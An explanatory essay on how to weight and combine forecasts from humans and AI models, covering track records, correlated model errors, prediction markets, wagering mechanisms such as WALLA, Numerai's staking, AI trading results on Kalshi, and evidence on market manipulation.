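The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each year it put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. When it combined forecasts, it gave more weight to people with better past scores.

The evidence for selecting superforecasters is good, because the project chose them on one year's questions and scored them on the next year's. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Some of this persistence may come from the elite teams, since working with other good forecasters improves accuracy. How much the weighting helped is less clear, because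 the project won the tournament easily but also used training, teamwork and selection.

The project also "extremised" its averages, pushing them away from 50%. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If each used a separate piece of evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 should be multiplied together, giving a combined forecast of 93%. If they all read the same article, the forecast should stay at 70%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that ties the right amount of extremising to how much the forecasters' information differs. AI systems that search the same news probably need less extremising than a varied group of people. The bot makers Metaculus surveyed in the spring disagreed about whether it helps.

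### Why simple averages are hard to beat

For more than fifty years, economists have compared ways of combining forecasts, and equal weights have often beaten sophisticated ones. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, the main explanation is that sophisticated weights, unlike equal ones, have to be estimated from limited data.

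Two forecasters are enough to show the problem. Suppose neither is biased, and the weaker one's typical error is 10% larger. If the stronger one's average squared error is 1, the combinations do as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the stronger forecaster | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
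| 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.976 | 0.955 |

When the errors are independent, perfect weights improve on equal ones by only 0.005. An error of 0.1 in an estimated weight makes the combined forecast worse by 0.022, so the overseer would do better to keep the weights equal. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis with the general result that a simple average can beat weights estimated from data when the best weights are close to equal.

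Correlation raises both the potential gain from weighting and the harm from a mistake. In the last row, an overseer who mistakes the weaker forecaster for the stronger will give the stronger one a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.70. The squared error is then 1.04, which is worse than using the stronger forecaster alone. Changing conditions add to the risk because, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points out, weights that were right for the old data may be wrong for the new.

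Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the puzzle is partly an artefact. They show that the usual tests have little power to detect a better combination, and that more efficient estimation can avoid this problem. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a failure to beat the average as proof that weighting is useless, but it doesn't help much when the record is too short to estimate anything well.

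Simple averages do badly when some forecasters are much worse than others. If two forecasters' errors are independent, an equal average of their forecasts beats the better forecaster alone as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than 73% larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the limit is only 13%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which individual performance varied widely. Combining the forecasts of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model's alone.

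### Models that make the same mistakes

Ten forecasts with correlated errors contain less information than ten independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the usual measure of this to the statistician Leslie Kish. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasters are worth 2.7. With 0.77 they are worth 1.26, and no number of additional forecasters can raise this above 1.3.

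The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. It is the average correlation between the errors of pairs of models. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from other studies. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors of two perfectly informed forecasters would have a correlation of 1. The models are old and may have learned some of the outcomes in training, although removing the most suspicious questions barely changed the result.

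Spiro seems too pessimistic in concluding that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one. Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations imply that a simple average of the three would have a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of them. That improvement of 0.011 is worth having, but it is small compared with the remaining gap to the Metaculus community's 0.084, which no weighting of these three models would be likely to close.

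*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on standard tests more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different developers. The tests did not use forecasting questions, but the pattern suggests that the top few models on a leaderboard should not be treated as independent.

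Weights based on individual records can't correct for errors that bots share. Suppose nine bots use one model and a tenth uses another, and all ten are equally accurate. A rule that weights each bot by its own record gives the first model 90% of the weight. If the nine make identical errors and the tenth's are independent, the combination's squared error is 82% of a single bot's. Splitting the weight equally between the two models would reduce it to 50%. How the first model's share is divided among its nine bots doesn't affect the error.

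Shared errors are a realistic worry for AI forecasting. Among the bot makers outside Metaculus who answered its spring survey, the ten highest-placed all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Their bots differ in how they search and what else they include, but a flaw in GPT-5.4 could still affect nearly all of them.

An overseer can choose better weights by considering how forecasters' errors relate to one another. The squared error of an average forecast exactly equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters give 0.8 and 0.5 to an event that happens, their average error is 0.145 and the variance is 0.0225, so the average forecast of 0.65 has an error of 0.1225. A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve the average if it disagrees with the others often enough.

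In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on Metaculus' scale, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

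Peng and colleagues used separate data to set the weights, in a much larger test with 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench. They sorted these into 16 groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest model in the group. With learned weights, they found such a pair in 11 of the 16 groups. The groups averaged about 70 candidate pairs each, so there were many chances for a pair to match the strongest model by luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

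### Ten bots or all of them

FutureEval shows how much an overseer can gain from a very crude use of records. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the team of ten top bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Compared with the Pros, the team of ten typically gave the actual outcome 0.3% less probability, and the larger team about 11% less.

In the spring, Metaculus chose the ten using only questions that the Pros hadn't answered, so the comparison wasn't unfairly scored on the same questions used to choose them. Metaculus has used this rule since early 2025, so the summer result is very probably out-of-sample too. But the selection and the test come from the same season, so the result can't show whether the ranking would last into the next one.

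The spring results also show why the separation matters. If Metaculus had ranked the bots on all the questions, cassi and jonahsingerbot would have been on the team instead of laertes and nostreambot. Cassi and jonahsingerbot were both among the top 20 individuals on the shared questions, counting the Pros, while laertes and nostreambot were not. The team would have looked stronger partly because Metaculus would have picked it already knowing who had done well.

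The spring's best bot scored −4.51 by itself, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about fifty bots. The differences among the small teams were mostly noise, and so were those among the leading bots. The top ten had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The bots' track records were a good reason to leave out the weakest ones, but gave hardly any reason to weight one of the top ten above another.

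## How does a stake become a weight?

Forecasters can choose how much to stake on each question. Several mechanisms turn these stakes into weights. The mechanisms differ in who pays for the forecast and in what they assume about the forecasters.

### Markets of Kelly bettors

In the simplest prediction market, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 65 cents as a probability of 65%. A trader who believes the chance is 80% should buy, but it isn't obvious how much. Betting everything maximises expected profit, yet a single loss would ruin the trader. The Kelly rule maximises the long-run growth of wealth instead, which is the same as maximising its expected logarithm. If the trader believes p and the price is m, the rule is to bet this fraction of their wealth on the event:

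(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the trader bets the fraction (m − p)/m against the event.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if every trader bets by the Kelly rule, the price at which the bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose forecaster A believes 0.8, forecaster B believes 0.5, and each has $50. The market price is 0.65. A bets 43% of its money ($21.43) on the event, and B bets 23% ($11.54) against it. If the event happens, A wins B's bet and has $61.54, while B has $38.46. Each forecaster's wealth has changed by a factor of its probability divided by the price, 0.8/0.65 for A and 0.5/0.65 for B. This is the same update as in Bayesian averaging, with wealth in place of weight. After five such events in a row, A has 91% of the money, which matches the share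 of the weight that Bayesian averaging gave the forecaster who said 0.8.

The market's total log loss (the log score with the sign reversed) can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. This is because the trader's share after any number of questions is w × exp(market's loss − trader's loss), and no share can be above 1. If ten traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 points.

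The weakness is that a forecaster's weight depends on starting wealth as well as track record. If a newcomer with 1% of the money gives each event a probability of 0.8 while everyone else says 0.5, ten events in a row have to happen before the newcomer holds half the wealth. A rich beginner has a large weight from the first question, with no record.

The basic result also assumes that traders learn nothing from the price. Many real bettors use "fractional Kelly", betting a fraction λ (lambda) of the recommended amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, so a cautious trader is in effect deferring partly to the market. The price then weights each belief by wealth times λ, so a trader's weight depends on both past success and present confidence. If B bets half the Kelly amount, the price in the example is 0.70 instead of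 0.65.

### Markets with a sponsor

Bets need two sides, and perhaps nobody would want to bet against an AI system about one hospital group's anaesthetic. Anyone who considered it should wonder what the system's operator knows. According to economists' "no-trade theorem", perfectly rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never bet against each other.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) solves this with a sponsor who will trade with anyone and is willing to lose some money in return for a forecast. There is always a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of their new forecast and pays the score of the old one. The payments in the middle cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people trade.

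With the log score, this is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe an equivalent version with shares. If traders hold q_1 shares in the first outcome, q_2 in the second and so on, the total they have paid is the change since opening in the cost function

C = b ln(exp(q_1/b) + … + exp(q_n/b))

and the current price of outcome i is

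exp(q_i/b) / (exp(q_1/b) + … + exp(q_n/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and a yes-or-no market opens at 0.5. Forecaster A believes 0.8 and buys 138.6 "yes" shares, which is enough to move the price to 0.8. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = $91.63. If the event happens, the shares pay $138.63 and A gains $47. If it doesn't, A loses $92. The log score gives the same amounts, since 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47 and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −92. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) makes the general point that a trader in such a market always faces a log scoring rule. A therefore does best to stop at its own belief. Its expected gain is $19.27 if it stops at 0.8, compared with $16.70 at 0.7 and $14.83 at 0.9.

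*LOPMM* (2026), a design for markets in combined bets, gives the sponsor's loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurred. The closing price can't be above 1, so if all n outcomes open at the same price, the loss is at most b ln n, which is $69 in the example.

The hospital's maximum loss is higher if the market opens at a different price. If it opens at the purchasing manager's estimate of 2%, again with b = 100, the hospital could lose up to $391 if the delivery fails and traders saw it coming. Its expected loss is at most $9.80 if 2% is right. An operator who moves the price to 7% risks $5.24 to win $125. If 7% is right, the operator's expected profit is $3.90, which won't pay for much research on the supplier. Raising b to 10,000 would increase that profit to $390, but it would also increase the hospital's maximum loss to about $39,000.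 Chen and Pennock call the choice of b more art than science.

The closing price here is the forecast of the last trader who was willing and able to change it, not an average. Any averaging has to happen in the traders' own reasoning, when they combine the current price with what they know. Money still limits influence, since a trader who can afford to lose only $20 can move the price from 0.5 to no more than 0.59. Chen and Pennock add that honesty is certain to be the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A trader who comes back later might profit by first misleading the others and then correcting the price.

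### Wagers without a sponsor

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a scheme that needs no sponsor. Each forecaster submits a probability and a wager, and all the wagers go into a pot. Once the outcome is known, a forecaster who wagered w gets back

w × (1 + s − average score)

where s is the forecaster's own score, here one minus its Brier score, and the average weights everyone's score by their wagers. If A says 0.8, B says 0.5, each wagers $10 and the event happens, their scores are 0.96 and 0.75. The average is 0.855, so A gains $1.05 and B loses the same amount. If the event doesn't happen, A loses $1.95.

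The best wager under this rule is either everything or nothing. Suppose a forecaster wagers w and expects a score of s, while the others wager W in total and it expects their average score to be r. Its expected profit is

w × (s − (ws + Wr)/(w + W)) = (s − r) × wW/(w + W)

Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, because profit rises with the score s and the Brier score is strictly proper. The last factor always grows with the wager w, so a risk-neutral forecaster who expects to beat the others should wager as much as the rules allow, and one who expects to do worse should wager nothing.

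A's expected edge over B is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Against B's $10, A expects to gain $0.45 from a $10 wager and $0.82 from a $100 wager, and it can't expect more than $0.90 however much it wagers. A would still want to wager all it could if its edge were only 0.001. An overseer can therefore learn from the wager that A expects to win and how much money it has, but not how big A thinks its edge is. Kelly bettors don't wager everything, because they are averse to risk. Lambert and colleagues mostly set the problem aside by assuming that players have fixed budgets and settle their wagers before they choose their forecasts.

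Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, prove that the Brier-score version of the scheme is essentially the only one with a short list of desirable properties. These include that better forecasts earn more on average, nobody gains by splitting a wager among fake accounts, the pot exactly covers all payments, and nobody can lose more than they wagered. But protection against fake accounts doesn't prevent shared errors, because separate operators can still wager on forecasts from the same model.

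The proof that honest reporting is best also requires that forecasters don't change their beliefs in response to one another. If they do, a forecaster's best report can differ slightly from what they believe, though the difference shrinks as each forecaster's share of the pot gets smaller.

### Wagers in proportion to the expected edge

Luo and colleagues changed the payout so that the size of a wager carries information. Their mechanism, WALLA, compares each language model only with the others and charges a fee that grows with the square of the wager:

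payout = w × (s − r − cw)

Here r is a score based only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive constant. If a model has an expected edge of a and wagers w, its expected payout is aw − cw². This is highest at w = a/(2c), or at zero if the edge is negative. With c = ½, the value used in the experiments, the best wager equals the expected edge, so A should wager 0.09 against B. If A wagered 0.18, its expected payout would be zero, and if it wagered 1, its expected loss would be 0.41. Honest forecasting is now best even for models that revise their beliefs after seeing the others' reports, because a model's own report no longer affects the score it is compared with.

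However, the wager depends on the edge a forecaster believes it has. If A and B both trust their own numbers completely, B also expects an edge of (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09, so they wager the same amount and the combined forecast is 0.65, the simple average. The wagers add information only if forecasters have some idea of when others know better. In WALLA, the models learn this from past payouts.

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and trained a small extra network for each. After a model processes the question, its network takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a wager. Each model's own payout is enough to calculate what its wager should have been, so no one has to share private data.

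The first test used four copies of Aloe on questions about medical research and gave the relevant abstract to one randomly chosen copy. The other tests used all four models, without extra information. "Central training" learns the weights with access to every model's internal state. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Question set | Best single model | Simple average | WALLA | Central training |
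|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, one copy has the abstract | 87.6 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

WALLA beat the simple average on every set but beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. The PubMedQA result is the most impressive. The copies differed only in what they had read, and no overall track record could have distinguished them, but they learned to wager almost nothing when they hadn't seen the abstract.

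The only forecasting test was BayesX, a synthetic set in which one copy of Gemma received evidence about each question. With four copies, WALLA's combined forecast was off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for a simple average of the forecasts and 6.5 for central training. With twelve copies, central training's error rose only to 7.9, but WALLA's rose to 24.0, probably because the small wagers from the eleven uninformed copies added up. Weighting copies by their apparent confidence did worst, with an error of 44.0 even with four copies, because the evidence in this set often makes an informed forecast less confident.

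These results show that models can learn to identify when they have an edge, at least on questions like those they trained on. They provide little evidence about real forecasting, because the models are small by current standards and nearly all the questions already had known answers.

WALLA also gives up the exact balance between wagers and payouts. When a good forecaster wagers a lot and a bad one wagers little, the loser's payment doesn't cover the winner's gain, and whoever runs the mechanism has to cover the shortfall. With c = ½, the shortfall is at most 0.5 per question, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst possible scores. Doubling c halves this limit but also halves the wagers. In the experiments with four different models, the participants lost instead. All four had negative average payouts on MMLU, which suggests that they overestimated their edges. Someone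 running one of these models with real money at risk would probably have stopped participating.

The organiser also has to choose between two versions of r. In the first, r is the average of the other models' scores. This allows arbitrage, which means a profit whatever happens. If A says 0.8, B says 0.5 and they wager equally, a third participant who knows nothing can report 0.65 and beat their average score by 0.0225 either way. In the second version, r is the score of the others' average forecast, so copying the average earns nothing. But a rival's improvement can raise a forecaster's expected payout. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.6 while its two rivals say 0.4 and 0.8 with equal wagers. If the first rival improves from 0.4 to 0.6, the rivals' average moves from 0.6 to 0.7, which the forecaster considers worse and therefore easier to beat. The two versions performed similarly in the experiments,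 so an organiser who expects strategic participants should probably choose the second.

### Numerai

The hedge fund Numerai uses stakes to weight machine-learning predictions. Participants train models on disguised stock-market data and submit a number for each stock. They can stake the company's cryptocurrency, NMR, but only on their own submissions. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, the fund trades on the Stake-Weighted Meta Model, the average of the submissions weighted by stake. A submission with no stake still gets a score, but its weight is zero.

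Numerai's *Staking* explains that any submission can do well by luck, and that a willingness to risk money separates genuine attempts from noise. After each round, a stake grows or shrinks in proportion to the model's score. For rounds in the main tournament since 6 November 2026, the return on a stake is

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

with a maximum gain of 200% and a maximum loss of 100%. NCORR is the prediction's correlation with later stock returns, after removing its exposure to a set of known signals. NMMC measures what the prediction adds to the Meta Model. A model with an NCORR of 0.02 and an NMMC of 0.005 would earn 32% on its stake. Scoring takes about twelve weeks, so no round under these rules will finish until early 2027.

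The NMMC term rewards predictions for adding something new, which weights based on individual records can't do. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains that the score uses only the part of a prediction that is unrelated to the Meta Model. A near-copy of what the fund already has therefore earns very little from this term, however accurate it is.

Numerai destroys the tokens staked on a losing model instead of keeping them or paying them to the winners. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, it doesn't use dollars because nobody can destroy them in the same way. The *FAQ* assures participants that the fund doesn't profit directly from their losses.

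Participants can add their winnings to later stakes, so their weight grows with success, much like a Kelly bettor's. But they can also buy more NMR at any time, so a large stake may reflect a good record, a rich owner or both. Numerai's *Scoring* separately defines a model's reputation as its average score over the past year, regardless of its stake. The company therefore has the data to compare weighting by stake with weighting by record, but it doesn't disclose the fund's performance, so outsiders can't tell whether stakes are the better choice.

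None of the honesty proofs above apply to Numerai, because its participants don't submit probabilities and its score is based on correlations instead of a proper scoring rule. The caps also slightly favour volatile predictions, since they cut off extreme losses sooner than extreme gains.

### What an AI system can stake

An AI system's stake could be its operator's money, credits that buy influence over later forecasts, or reward in training. The proofs cover these to different degrees.

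They fit best when the stake is the operator's money. The operator decides which model to run and whether to alter its answers, and the model doesn't have to be told about the money. If the operator is risk-neutral and has no outside interest in the forecast, it does best to submit its honest estimate. Lambert and colleagues argue that risk-neutrality is reasonable when the amounts are small. But small amounts are easily outweighed by other interests, such as those of the operator who also sells back-up anaesthetic.

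Credits that carry over from one question to the next are harder to analyze. The proofs for the wagering schemes treat each question separately, so they don't consider reasons a forecaster could have to misreport when there are several questions. In Lambert and colleagues' scheme, for example, a good forecaster earns more when its rivals wager more. It could do badly on minor questions on purpose, so that its rivals learn to wager heavily against it on an important one. The Kelly result covers a series of questions, but it assumes that traders value credits logarithmically and ignore their own effect on the price. Luo and colleagues prove a similar result, that reinvested winnings reproduce Bayesian averaging, but they assume that the models report honestly and wager everything they have.

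The models in the WALLA experiments received training reward. However, this reward trained only the wagers and left the forecasts unchanged, so the experiments don't test whether stakes make models honest. If developers also trained the forecasts on this reward, honest probabilities would earn the highest expected reward. That doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest answer, or that the model will still give it on unfamiliar questions.

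After training ends, the model can no longer lose anything by wagering. If the hospital asked a WALLA model about its anaesthetic, the size of the wager would reflect how the model had done on similar questions in training, so for an overseer it would be closer to a track record than to a stake.

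## Do stakes or track records weight forecasters better?

In direct experimental comparisons, forecasts weighted by track record have done at least as well as market prices. But the forecasters were volunteers with weak incentives, and the experiments hardly tested the case where stakes should help most, when finding something out costs money.

Stakes and records also overlap. In a market of Kelly bettors, each trader's share of the wealth changes in the same way as the weight a Bayesian would give that trader's forecasts, so accumulated winnings are a track record. Stakes also let a trader bet heavily on one question and lightly on the next, whereas a record usually gives a forecaster the same weight on both. A market with enough money in it pays people to do research. It also lets outsiders buy influence without any record, which helps if they know something and does harm if they are foolish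 or want to mislead.

### Markets against weighted polls

The largest test came from the Good Judgment Project. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to "prediction polls", and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while poll forecasters stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison left out the superforecasters, so they can't explain the result.

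Market prices beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Atanasov later wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that this reduced error by 10–20%, and that about twenty questions were enough to make a person's record useful. The winning polls let groups of up to 15 people work together, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, so some of the advantage probably came from teamwork.

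A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same people for both methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked 535 traders in the project's market to state their own probability before every order. They then compared the market price on 113 questions with several ways of combining the stated beliefs. (Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the ones here are half as large.)

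| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.109 |
| The same, extremised | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the extremised beliefs | 0.105 |

The market beat the simple average by 0.028. Dropping old beliefs, which has nothing to do with stakes, closed 0.017 of this gap. The remaining 0.011 might be due to the size of people's bets and the wealth of the better traders. Weighting people mainly by their past accuracy gained 0.016, more than enough to close the rest of the gap.

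The full formula's lead over the price could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The average of price and beliefs was significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004), so the traders knew things that the price didn't reflect. But adding the price to the beliefs didn't improve on the average score of the beliefs alone.

The project may still have needed a market. The traders saw the current price and the best offers before they stated their beliefs, so those beliefs already reflected much of the information in the market. The stakes were also weak. Everyone who traded on at least 25 events got the same $250 gift card, and otherwise they competed only for a place on the leaderboard and a chance to become superforecasters.

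The experiments give little support to the idea that people bet more when they know more. Atanasov writes that poll forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than others, and that traders often misjudged when to make large bets. Judging by the WALLA experiments, AI systems may be better at deciding how much to bet after training.

### Real money and play money

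If stakes improve forecasts, real money should beat play money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared TradeSports, which used real money, with NewsFutures, which used play money, over the 2003–04 season of American football. They found that play money did just as well, and speculate that two opposing forces cancelled out. Real money may attract more effort, while play money may be closer to a pure track record, because traders accumulate it mostly by having been right rather than by bringing in money from outside the market.

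Football is a poor test of whether paying for research helps, though. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves et al., 2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted final scores only 3% more accurately than a statistical model with three parameters, and only 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. When such different methods perform almost equally well, better incentives can't make much difference. The hospital's question about its anaesthetic is different because one phone call to the right person at the supplier might nearly settle it, and a real-money market gives whoever makes the call a reason to trade on the answer.

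### Profit as a measure of skill

It would be convenient if we could rank AI forecasters by how much money they make. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. From 9 February the models could also trade with real money on Polymarket. The third column of the table shows how often a model made a profit on positions it held until the question resolved.

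| Model | Kalshi return | Profitable Kalshi positions | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

The model with the best return on Kalshi ranked only fourth by share of profitable positions, and the model with the best return on Polymarket made no trades there.

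The Kalshi losses suggest that none of these models had an edge big enough to cover its trading costs. But they are a bad guide to which model forecasts best, because the expected profit on a share depends on which side of the price a forecast falls, not on how close it is to the truth. Suppose the market price is 60% and the true probability is 70%. One AI system forecasts 70% and another forecasts 95%. Both buy shares at 60 cents and can expect to make 10 cents a share. Yet the first system's expected Brier score is better than the market's by 0.1² = 0.01, while the second's is worse by 0.25² − 0.1² = 0.0525.

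The total profit also depends on the size of the bet. Under the Kelly rule, the first system would bet 25% of its money and the second 87.5%. Prediction Arena let models put at most 15% of their account into one market, so these two systems might well have made the same bets and the same profits.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object more generally that profit mixes forecasting skill with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Trading costs also affect profit. Zhang and colleagues say that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% of its bet even if its forecast was perfect, and the models sold more than half of their positions early. The percentage of positions that make money is also a poor measure of skill, because a 20-cent share that pays out 30% of the time is a good purchase even though it usually loses.

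Profits are also very noisy. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets went wrong together, and it finished down 20%. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were about the weather, so even a reliable ranking would mostly have measured skill at forecasting the weather.

AI forecasting companies report much better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander relays Preseen's claim that its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25%. We should treat these claims differently. If all prices are fair, betting leaves expected wealth unchanged, so the chance of multiplying your money by K can't be more than 1/K. That limit is about 1 in 57,000 for Preseen's result and 80% for a 25% gain.

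Selection bias makes the smaller gain even less informative. Alexander heard these stories around a prediction-market conference, and people whose bots had lost money had less reason to tell theirs. Prediction Arena, by contrast, reported every account it opened. If a few hundred companies and hobbyists run trading bots, many of them will be up 25% at some point by luck. Producing Preseen's result by luck would take tens of thousands of attempts, so if the claim is accurate, the system almost certainly had a real edge over the prices it traded at.

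But the system could choose which prices to bet against. Alexander thinks it succeeded because an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes, which a human trader doesn't have time to do. The founder told him that the system couldn't repeat its success because it had already made the easy profits. Its trading record is good evidence that it can find bad prices, but much weaker evidence of how accurate it would be on a question that an overseer chose.

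### Price manipulation

Supporters of prediction markets often argue that money protects a price from manipulation, because anyone who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to those who push it back. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulators can even make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit by trading against them gives other traders a reason to become informed.

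Early laboratory results were encouraging. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran markets in which some traders got a bonus for a higher median price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders allowed for this and the manipulation failed. But everyone knew which way the manipulators were pushing the price, and the manipulators bore their own trading losses.

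Deck and colleagues removed both protections. Their manipulators knew the true outcome, had plenty of cash and earned money only when people watching the market made bad forecasts. They could destroy the information in the market's prices and mislead these forecasters, although the unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so their result is better evidence that manipulation can work than of how often it would succeed.

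Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long manipulation affects prices on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at about 10 points and was 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and still 5.6 after 60 days.

Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for those whose question did not, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

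These markets were small and very cheap to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, paid in a currency that users could only donate to charity. They then repeated the experiment in 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. An average of $15.72 moved a price by 4 points, and a gap remained on each of the next six days. They did not test the largest markets, but their model predicts that a push of the same size would last longer there because other traders would have to pay more to undo it.

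The pushes probably lasted because traders learn from prices. A sudden 5-point jump might come from someone who knows something, and other traders can't easily tell whether it does. If they ignored every unexplained trade, they would also ignore insiders, whose information makes the market useful.

A market on the hospital's anaesthetic would be especially easy to manipulate. In the sponsored market described earlier, a trader risks only $5.24 by moving the price from 2% to 7%. A seller of back-up stock would readily risk that to gain a $10,000 sale. The seller would first need a forecaster with a good record to have the same influence on a record-weighted average.

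### Thin and long-dated markets

Few important questions attract much trading. In Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, reviewed about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and judged that only 6,797 could be useful to anyone but the bettors. Kalshi's weekly COVID markets averaged $8,000 in trading each. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with higher volume were more accurate, but Schwarz found no significant relationship in shorter ones, which made up about three quarters of the sample. This may be because entertaining topics attract a lot of money from people who know little about them.

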